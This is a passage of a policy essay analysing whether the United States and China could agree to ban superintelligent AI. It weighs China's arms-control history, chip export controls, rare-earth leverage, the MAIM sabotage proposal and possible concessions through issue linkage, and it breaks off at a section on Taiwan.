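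China moved slightly toward nuclear talks in November 2026. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation, according to the text in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026). They set no date and promised no cuts. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi also called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders have for decades, and proposed a way for the three to communicate in a crisis.

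On the flight home, Trump told Reuters that Xi agreed with the concept of limits but that it was very hard for any country with 4,000 weapons to give up half. Halving its arsenal would still leave the United States with about three times as many nuclear weapons as China.

### How Taiwan stopped the arms-control talks

China has sometimes refused even to talk. In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first formal arms control talks in almost five years. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that the country would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan.

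*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan that Washington had approved since the meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. They included $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking a target. The State Department replied that China was undermining strategic stability by tying nuclear talks to Taiwan.

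Taiwan may not have been China's only reason for suspending nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier meetings between officials and experts from the two countries. If Beijing expected little from another round, it could protest over Taiwan and lose almost nothing.

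A ban would have to survive such disputes for decades. Suspending inspections could be more serious than suspending a dialogue, because each side might not know whether the other had resumed training.

### Did China need its own Cuban Missile Crisis?

Analysts disagree about why China refuses limits. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe, and that Chinese leaders never had a similar experience.

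McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to Washington. He also says China has a poor record of keeping arms-control promises, though he does not list the cases.

The claim about 1962 needs qualification. In 1969, after border clashes, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a strike. China then sought better relations with the United States instead of negotiating arms limits with Moscow. China's government still cites "nuclear threats and blackmail" in its white paper as the reason it built the bomb. Chinese leaders have faced nuclear danger, but as the weaker side, and they concluded that they needed stronger weapons.

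China's small arsenal also gives it a practical reason for secrecy. A country with few missiles is safer if its rivals don't know exactly where they are, so inspections would weaken China's security more than that of the United States. The white paper accordingly says that transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions. China has accepted regular foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997, but that treaty bans chemical weapons for every member, and its inspections don't expose a Chinese deterrent.

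If the size of China's arsenal is the main obstacle, China should become more willing to negotiate as it catches up. If the obstacle is that Chinese leaders lack a formative scare, catching up will make little difference until they have one. China's agreement to the Shenzhen dialogue fits the first explanation better, though a promise to talk about risks is weak evidence that China would accept limits.

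For AI, the first explanation suggests that China would be more open to a ban if it were nearly level with the United States. McGuire thinks instead that a much larger American lead would frighten Beijing into accepting limits. The nuclear record so far offers little support for this view, since China has responded to its inferiority by building more weapons.

### Which of these conditions would an ASI ban meet?

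The cases differ in what China was offered, how hard others pressed it and how the terms treated it compared with its rivals:

| Agreement | What China stood to gain | Outside pressure | Treatment compared with rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty and Kigali | Money, technology | Trade sanctions | Ten extra years | Joined, mostly complied |
| NPT | Recognised nuclear status | Diplomatic | Same rights as the other four powers | Joined, kept its weapons |
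| Test ban | An end to rivals' tests | Diplomatic | Same halt, after fewer tests | Signed, never ratified |
| WTO | Secure export markets | Less secure access if outside | Many special conditions | Joined, mixed record |
| Hacking pledge | Avoiding sanctions | Criminal charges, sanctions threat | Same promise by both | Fewer intrusions, cause disputed |
| 2020 purchases | A halt to new tariffs | Tariffs | Targets for China only | 57% of target |
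| Nuclear limits | Limits on rivals | American requests | Might fix its inferiority | Refused |

A ban looks more equal for China than a freeze on warheads, because it would impose the same ceiling on training in both countries, much like the test ban, which China signed. But the United States would keep its advantage in chips, and Chinese negotiators could easily adapt their nuclear formula to argue that the country with the most computing power has the primary duty to cut.

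A latecomer's exemption would be harder to copy. The world could tolerate ten more years of Chinese CFCs because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer could recover. It could not give China ten extra years to train more powerful models if a single ASI might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Extra time would make more sense for China's chip production, if inspectors could confirm the chips ran only existing models.

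Payments like those that worked for ozone would matter little to China in a deal on ASI. The $540 million that governments gave the ozone fund for three years equals about 0.3% of the 2025 value of China's core AI industries. Pfluger also argues that the ozone treaty is a poor template because chemical companies found affordable substitutes, and consumers did not care what cooled their refrigerators. Existing AI and specialised systems could do some of what more advanced models would do, but nobody can offer China a safe substitute for ASI.

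The offer of status would be unusually strong, because China would be one of only two founding members of the MIRI council, whereas it is one of five recognised nuclear powers under the NPT. But the NPT let China keep the weapons it already had, while a ban would require it to give up a technology that might one day end American superiority.

Pressure seems to have worked best when other governments asked for something China could give up without serious harm. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, draws on the political scientist William Norris to argue that economic pain will not make a state give up an interest it regards as existential. By this reasoning, trade sanctions could change Beijing's policy on refrigerants but might fail on AI if China's leaders thought the country's survival depended on the technology.

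The scientific case for banning ASI is weaker than the case for protecting the ozone layer was, because nobody can measure the danger from ASI as researchers measured the ozone hole. Researchers also knew which chemicals to remove. China's scientists have warned about AI as they once did about ozone, but even with agreement on the science, China did not join the Montreal Protocol until the protocol had a fund for developing countries.

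A ban would at least cover few companies at first, though the MIRI draft's rules on small clusters would apply much more widely. The China Focus essay counts about two dozen frontier AI organisations in the two countries, which is closer to China's twelve CFC factories than to the tens of thousands of exporters affected by a trade war.

Support inside the Chinese government would also help. The environment agency backed the ozone treaty partly because it would run the fund's projects, which gave the weak agency more staff, training and authority. A ban could give the Cyberspace Administration new powers too, but the agency would have no foreign money for the companies it stopped.

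## What pressure can each side apply, and does it bring a deal closer?

The United States can withhold the chips that China needs for AI, and China can withhold minerals that American factories need. Either could also threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects. Such pressure might make a ban look better than continuing to race. But so far, Washington and Beijing have mostly traded chips for minerals and calmer trade relations, and neither has publicly asked the other to limit AI in return.

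### How the chip controls work

Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to chips that companies such as Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. The 2023 rules also covered more of the equipment used to make advanced chips, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

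The equipment controls may matter more in the long run because they limit what China can make for itself. Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Huawei is now the main domestic supplier, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Huawei struggles mainly to get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, expects Huawei's output to fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes five times as many chips.

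According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could until recently rent time on them, apparently legally, in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where data centres multiplied to serve them.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,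 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. They can't avoid the rule by training a model themselves and handing it to a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing sold as a service, and that it had lobbied for a law on the subject.

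Even with perfect enforcement, the rule would not be a substitute for a ban. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s without exceeding the limit. At full speed, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about two weeks.

It is hard to say how much computing power China will lose under the rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about an eighth of the world's total, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, compared with the roughly 5% they own. The two estimates differ in method, but they suggest that Chinese developers rely heavily on chips they do not legally own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the rented portion alone at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for all sources,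 and cloud companies don't publish the data that would show which estimate is right.

Prices are clearer evidence of a shortage. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing's Import Curbs*, which relays a Reuters report.

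### From the H20 to the H200

Trump has repeatedly used chips in bargaining. In April 2025, his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export controls. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Trump then arranged for the US government to receive 15% of the revenue from these sales, according to Sega's *След призив от Тръмп Nvidia върна Дженсън Хуанг начело на компанията*, a Bulgarian news report.

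In December 2025, after he and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. The conditions included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and checks on the buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia also could not sell China more than half as many as it sold to American customers.

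By the end of May 2026, Washington had approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, Head Topics reports. But in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

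By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter and gave no public reason for stopping.

Chinese companies want American hardware, despite the small number of H200 deliveries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of the less powerful Nvidia graphics cards that the controls allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to The AZB. Beijing kept most of the H200s out because it worries about depending on American technology.

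That caution keeps a lot of computing power from Chinese companies. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have more than half as much computing power as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A government that thought it was in a close race to ASI would have good reason to let them in. By Fearon's reasoning, Beijing's willingness to leave them in storage is better evidence of its priorities than a speech, although Beijing may also be holding out for better terms.

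### Do the controls create leverage?

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's former and first director of AI strategy and policy, believes US export controls have made serious talks possible. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in May 2026, he describes meeting Communist Party advisers and the directors of Chinese AI laboratories. They complained about export controls and other American restrictions, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall wants the two governments to cooperate on a few shared dangers, including runaway AI, while Washington tightens the controls. He does not propose relaxing them in exchange for anything or call for a ban.

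Other supporters of export controls would use them to obtain a mutual halt. They reason that the controls make racing less attractive to China by reducing its chance of winning. If Washington lifted them first, China would be better able to race and have less reason to sign. These supporters therefore want the United States to relax the controls only as part of a treaty, as countries give up weapons under an arms-control agreement rather than before it. They add that the diplomatic damage from the controls is already done, so lifting them now would recover little goodwill.

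The worked example supports part of this argument. If controls lowered an optimistic China's estimate of its chances from 55% to 30%, a deal would become possible at a danger of 2%. But if both governments agree on the odds, a larger American lead doesn't make a deal easier to reach, because it raises the most that China would offer and the least that the United States would accept by the same amount.

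Critics reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China and that trust is much scarcer. In their view, each new restriction makes Beijing more certain that Washington wants dominance, speeds up China's efforts to replace American chips, and makes later talks harder. They accept that lifting the restrictions would not fully restore trust, but they think it would help more than keeping them.

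American politicians have given Beijing good reason to think that Washington wants dominance. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* called the November rule part of a policy of "technological containment". Global Times is a state newspaper, so the quotation shows what Beijing wants readers to hear, which may not be what its leaders privately think.

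These statements also weaken the case for the controls as leverage. Pressure can win a concession only if the other side expects relief in return. Washington has eased chip controls during trade negotiations, but it has not publicly offered to ease them if China stops training more powerful models. China therefore has little reason to expect that offering limits on AI would bring relief from the controls.

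Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the argument about self-reliance. He told Congress that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He also has a large financial interest, since he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues the opposite, that selling chips to China would boost its domestic chip industry.

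Huawei has gained customers. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But Chinese factories can barely keep up with its orders, so competition from Nvidia would probably not reduce its output much at present. Beijing also kept most of the H200s out after Washington allowed their sale, so easing the controls does not seem to weaken its wish for self-reliance. The early controls may have strengthened that wish, but Washington can't undo that effect just by lifting them.

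The effect on talks is harder to judge. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and the dispute could affect the first AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Still, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen days later, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout. Beijing has not suspended the AI talks over chips, although it suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

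Beall says the first US–China AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, but by then the chip controls were 19 months old and BIS had already tightened them once. When the two leaders agreed on a new dialogue in September 2026, Washington had recently loosened the controls. This makes it difficult to credit the controls for the agreement, though it doesn't prove that loosening them helped, because AI had also become much more capable in the meantime.

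### What would easing the controls be worth?

The value of a concession depends on which control Washington eases, and on whether it could restore the control if China broke the deal.

| What Washington could allow | Apparent value to Beijing | Could Washington reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sales | Low, since Beijing has blocked most of them | Future sales only |
| Sales of newer chips | Higher, though Beijing might limit these too | Future sales only |
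| Renting chips abroad | High | Yes, by ending access |
| Sales of chipmaking equipment | Probably the highest | Only future sales and servicing |

More H200 licences would be a weak offer while 600,000 of the chips remain in storage. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. By then, those chips could be worth much less to China.

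Chipmaking equipment would help China become self-reliant, which is what Beijing wants most. Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls the equipment controls crucial to America's technological lead, so Washington would be reluctant to give them up. Lifting them would also conflict with the MIRI draft's limits on chipmaking. The two governments could avoid the conflict by allowing only equipment for chips the draft doesn't restrict, though some machines can make both kinds.

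Access to rented chips looks more useful for bargaining. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US* that "the decisive question is whether Washington changes the restrictions themselves". Washington could do so by granting licences under the existing rule, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

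Trump may not have much time to make such an offer. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and politicians in both parties want tighter controls. The Republican senator Tom Cotton says Congress will pass them "one way or the other". If Congress writes the November rule into law, the president may no longer be able to trade it away by himself. A promise to relax the law would be harder to obtain, but Beijing might trust it more because Congress would have voted for it.

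The United States could also sell chips on condition that it can monitor them. It currently knows little about what happens to chips after delivery. New Matrix, a company approved to buy H200s, gave the address of an empty building near Beijing, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Congressman Gregory Meeks said that Huang acknowledged in closed testimony that some American AI chips had reached China illegally (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

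In Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), Huang says Nvidia has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. That might help find a missing chip, but inspectors enforcing a ban would also have to know whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one. Selling chips only to declared sites, where inspectors could check their use, would be a very different concession from selling chips that a buyer could move or resell. It would let China run more copies of existing models without giving it the means to build ASI secretly.

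Beijing might refuse chips that Americans could monitor. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Renting chips in overseas data centres would avoid putting monitored chips on Chinese soil, and the data centre could cut off a customer that broke the rules. The November rule therefore restricts the kind of access that would be easiest to offer during a ban and withdraw after a violation. But relying on rented chips would leave China dependent on foreign suppliers, which Beijing has tried to avoid.

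### China's minerals and its market

China's strongest economic leverage is its control over minerals. It dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. It also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

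Beijing has used this control in response to American pressure. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the Biden administration tightened the chip controls. In 2025, it restricted rare earths when Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145%. It agreed to lift the restrictions after trade talks in Geneva in May. It went ahead with lifting them even though Washington had just issued new guidance against using Huawei's AI chips, according to the Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend*.

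The next confrontation shows more clearly what China could gain from applying pressure. On 29 September 2025, Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) reports that the change could have affected tens of thousands of companies and that China's commerce ministry called it "extremely malicious". In October, Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths. Under the truce that followed, China paused the new controls and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). The truce also covered tariffs, so the rare earth controls don't fully explain the outcome, but China obtained relief from a technology restriction that its protests had not stopped.

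China achieved less with minerals in 2026. Its threat of new restrictions did not prevent the November rule on remote access, and Beijing did not immediately carry the threat out. Instead, on 24 November, it extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral" of American controls and should hold off on rare earths, because reimposing those restrictions would destroy the truce.

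China's mineral controls also give its customers a reason to find other suppliers, much as American chip controls do for China. On 17 November, Trump promoted deals with Australia, India and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times. If those deals succeed, China will have less leverage, so it might do better to bargain soon, while the United States has an incentive to wait.

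A Chinese embargo on minerals would be a poorly targeted way to press for an ASI ban, because it could hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers long before it affected a data centre that already had its chips. It might work better as a penalty for breaking an agreement than as a way to force Washington to sign one.

Beijing can also use access to the Chinese market as leverage, because American companies that want to sell there have a reason to lobby for looser controls. Huang lobbied for them for years. But by keeping H200s out, Beijing reduces the sales that motivate Nvidia to lobby, and since the scandal American politicians have become more suspicious of anyone who argues for looser controls. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura says in The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* that a new Congress critical of the truce is likely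 to push for tighter chip restrictions.

### Would threats of sabotage help?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a harsher form of pressure, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin covertly and, if that failed, openly attack data centres. Since every government would expect this response, none would have much reason to try.

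Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major AI powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are easier to disrupt than to defend. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities. Inspections could then reassure each side that the other's projects were harmless. The threat of sabotage might push rivals towards agreed limits, which would be safer than guessing which project the other would attack.

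In the worked example, if the threat of sabotage meant that neither country could win the race, the prize for winning would disappear while the danger of catastrophe remained. Both would prefer a ban at any level of danger above zero. But a government that fully trusted the threat might see no need for a ban, since it would expect sabotage to stop any dangerous project. The proposal helps negotiations most if both governments believe the threat enough to stop racing but also fear that it could fail or start a war.

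The threat is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. A missile launch is visible and its meaning is clear, whereas an AI project may become much more capable through a new training method that outsiders can't see. Its rivals might not recognise the danger until the decisive work is finished, or they might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. A defender of MAIM could answer that the possibility of attack would make developers cautious even if governments weren't certain what their rivals were doing. This may be true of large, visible data centres, but the threat could also encourage developers to hide or disperse their work, which would make a later ban harder to verify.

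Sabotage might also only delay a project. The attacked country could rebuild from copies of its models and its researchers' knowledge, perhaps at better-protected sites, and it would have a reason to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to hold back while a rival's AI still looks harmless, in which case they might act too late. A government that doubts ASI is near would also be less willing to risk a war to stop it, which weakens its threat of sabotage.

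The last-resort attacks in the MIRI draft would involve less guesswork than attacks under MAIM, because the training limit and the inspections would already be in place. A government would know which act might provoke an attack and could prove that it had not committed that act. Under MAIM, governments would rely on the threat of attack before they had agreed on either the limit or the inspections.

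## What could each side concede in exchange?

Besides using pressure to make refusing a deal worse, each side could offer concessions to make accepting one more attractive. Most of what Washington and Beijing could offer each other has little to do with AI, so they would probably rely on issue linkage, which means negotiating two or more matters together so that gains on one offset losses on another. Richard Nixon used it with Japan around 1970, when he tied the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945, to limits on Japanese textile exports.

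### How a second issue can make or break a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979) apply the economics of exchange to diplomacy in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. If two countries care most about different issues, each can make concessions that matter little to it in exchange for ones that matter a lot.

The worked example shows how this could make a ban worthwhile for both sides. Suppose the danger is 2% and China puts its own chance of winning at 55%. Racing is then worth +19.2 to the United States and −10.2 to China, so the United States would lose more from a ban than China would gain. Payments couldn't close the gap because the earlier example assumed that a payment was worth the same to both sides. Now suppose that China can also guarantee supplies of rare earths. China loses 5 by giving up some leverage, but the guarantee is worth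 25 to American factories and arms makers. As before, the numbers are only illustrations.

| Compared with racing and no guarantee | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | −19.2 | +10.2 |
| Rare-earth guarantee alone | +25 | −5 |
| Both together | +5.8 | +5.2 |

The United States would refuse the ban alone and China would refuse to give the guarantee for nothing, but both would sign the package.

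China's guarantee of mineral supplies is useful as a concession only if China hasn't already traded it for something else. Beijing has made promises about minerals in return for calmer trade relations, and Washington would not make new concessions for supplies it already expects to receive. The same applies to American concessions on trade.

Adding a second issue can also wreck a deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, finds that adding issues may create or enlarge the bargaining range, but may also shrink or destroy it, or let a powerful country extract one-sided gains. Suppose both governments agree on the odds and put the danger at 5%. A ban alone is then better than racing by 12 for the United States and by 88 for China, so both would sign. If China also insists on a change in Taiwan policy that is worth minus 40 to the United States, the package leaves the United States 28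 worse off than racing. The United States would then refuse, and neither country would get the ban, even though both prefer it to racing.

China might be bluffing, because it has more to lose from failure, but Washington would have to guess. Tollison and Willett observed in 1979 that most well-known attempts at linkage were made by countries trying to use their strength on one issue to win concessions on others. A government can even create a problem and then ask for something in return for removing it. The autumn 2025 truce over blacklists and rare earths left each side roughly where it had started.

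Adding issues to the deal also adds opponents. A senator who favours a ban might vote against it because the package also cuts tariffs that protect factories in his state. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that linking issues makes negotiating harder. A very generous offer can also backfire, because the other side can infer how frightened the giver is and demand more.

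Governments therefore sometimes refuse to link issues. When Trump asked Xi in September 2026 to stop any help to Iran, the American ambassador, David Perdue, said Washington had made clear that Iran had nothing to do with Taiwan, according to Exame's *Trump pede fim de ajuda da China ao Irã* (2026).

A good concession would be valuable to the receiver and require little sacrifice from the giver. The giver should be able to withdraw it if the other side cheats, and to deliver it in stages so that neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. It also helps if few people at home or abroad can block it.

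### Tariffs and blacklists

Beijing has often publicly asked for lower tariffs. After their September summit, the US and Chinese governments proposed cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side, but they had not finalised the plan by mid-November, according to The Business Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting in Shenzhen* (2026). Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research asked CNA how the two countries could discuss a broader deal if they couldn't deliver even this one.

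Tariff cuts would help Chinese exporters without giving China any chips, so they wouldn't weaken a ban. Washington could also make the cuts product by product, perhaps after each successful round of inspections. But they would do nothing for China's security or its technology, and Beijing may doubt that they would last. Between February and May 2025, the United States raised its additional tariffs on Chinese goods from 10% to 145%, then cut them to 30%, for reasons unrelated to AI.

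Restoring tariffs after a violation has become harder since the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. He replaced them with a temporary 10% duty on all countries under another law, and in July added 12.5% on goods from 60 trading partners over forced labour, according to Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey*. A president can evidently still find legal grounds for tariffs, though it may take months. Even if tariffs could be restored quickly, a government that expected to build ASI first would be very unlikely to stop because of them.

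Removing companies from the trade blacklist is probably worth more to Beijing, judging by its reaction when Washington extended the list to their subsidiaries. American suppliers need a licence to sell to listed companies. Washington could remove firms one at a time and put them back quickly, though it could not recover anything they had bought in the meantime. But some of these companies want chips or chipmaking equipment, which a ban would have to control, so Washington could start with firms whose business has little to do with either.

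Congress could make this offer irrelevant. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that this was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing, though that is his interpretation and not a Chinese negotiating position. If he is right, Beijing might value a promise from Trump to veto the bill more than the removal of a few companies, but the promise would bind only Trump.

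### A share in existing models

Existing AI would stay in use under a ban, so the United States could offer China a share of its benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats benefit sharing mainly as a way to attract countries far behind the leaders. It also cites Claire Dennis and others, who suggest that leading countries may favor benefit sharing because it could increase their share of the world market. China is a less obvious candidate because it has capable models of its own.

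Washington could let Chinese companies use American models on American servers. It would give up little by doing so, and it could cut off access within hours. Beijing might not want access that Washington can cut off so easily. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that American developers officially bar Chinese users, but that many Chinese researchers get in through foreign proxies and the Chinese authorities have tolerated this. More recently the authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models, claiming that security flaws let the United States watch what they do. MacCarthy also points out that Washington has used export controls to decide who may use American models.

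Handing over the weights would be worth much more to China, because it could run the models without American permission. But the United States could never get them back. If the ban collapsed, China would resume the race without its present lag in models. Assuming that made the odds even, a renewed race at a danger of 2% would be worth −20 to the United States instead of +19.2. American strategists would probably see that as giving up their fallback, although a weaker fallback would also give Washington a stronger reason to keep the ban. Handing over only older models would reduce both the risk to the United States and the value to China.

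*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree, before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. But the essay acknowledges that the winner would no longer have a reason to share once superintelligence exists.

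This pact is designed for a race, but the two governments could adapt it to the end of a ban by agreeing now to share whatever ASI produces if it ever becomes legal. That would address China's fear of being behind when development restarts. But Washington would give up almost nothing for decades, so Beijing would have good reason to give the promise little weight.

### An equal vote and a smaller American programme

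The MIRI draft already offers China top-level status equal to that of the United States. Beijing has not asked for this, since neither government has proposed a ban, but Xi says relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). A veto would put that principle into practice. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post similarly suggests that the two countries could use a treaty to govern computing power "on equal terms", in place of controls that the United States imposes alone.

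Washington would have to give a country with far fewer chips an equal say over how everyone uses them. A country accused of cheating could also veto the finding against it. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by supporting separate intelligence gathering, so that the United States and China could each reach a conclusion without the other's vote. The two governments could also limit the veto to rule changes and let inspectors determine the facts.

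Washington could give China an equal say gradually, starting with a joint technical group and adding voting rights as China admits inspectors. But Washington could revoke a veto only by leaving the agreement. Senators might reject the arrangement, and a president who opposes "globalist regulation" of AI would have to explain why this was different. Countries without a veto could also object.

If Beijing applied its nuclear formula to AI, it would ask the United States to accept stricter limits than China. Scher and colleagues admit that even equal limits would impose costs on companies and financial markets. Much stricter limits for the United States than for China seem unrealistic. By the rough Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates given earlier, the United States would have to switch off more than four-fifths of its AI chips just to match the computing power available to Chinese companies.

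As a smaller step, American companies could stop their largest training runs a few months before Chinese companies do, which would also help show that Washington's fear of ASI was real. If China did not follow, the American companies could start again, having lost only time. Washington could phase in the halt by lowering a limit on the size of training runs every few months.

The US government has some of the tools it would need to enforce a ban. MacCarthy describes a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release, though controlling training would go further than controlling releases. AI companies and their investors would resist such controls, and so might officials who share the administration's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

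### Why Taiwan is a poor thing to trade

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. Beijing claims it and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but is its main arms supplier.

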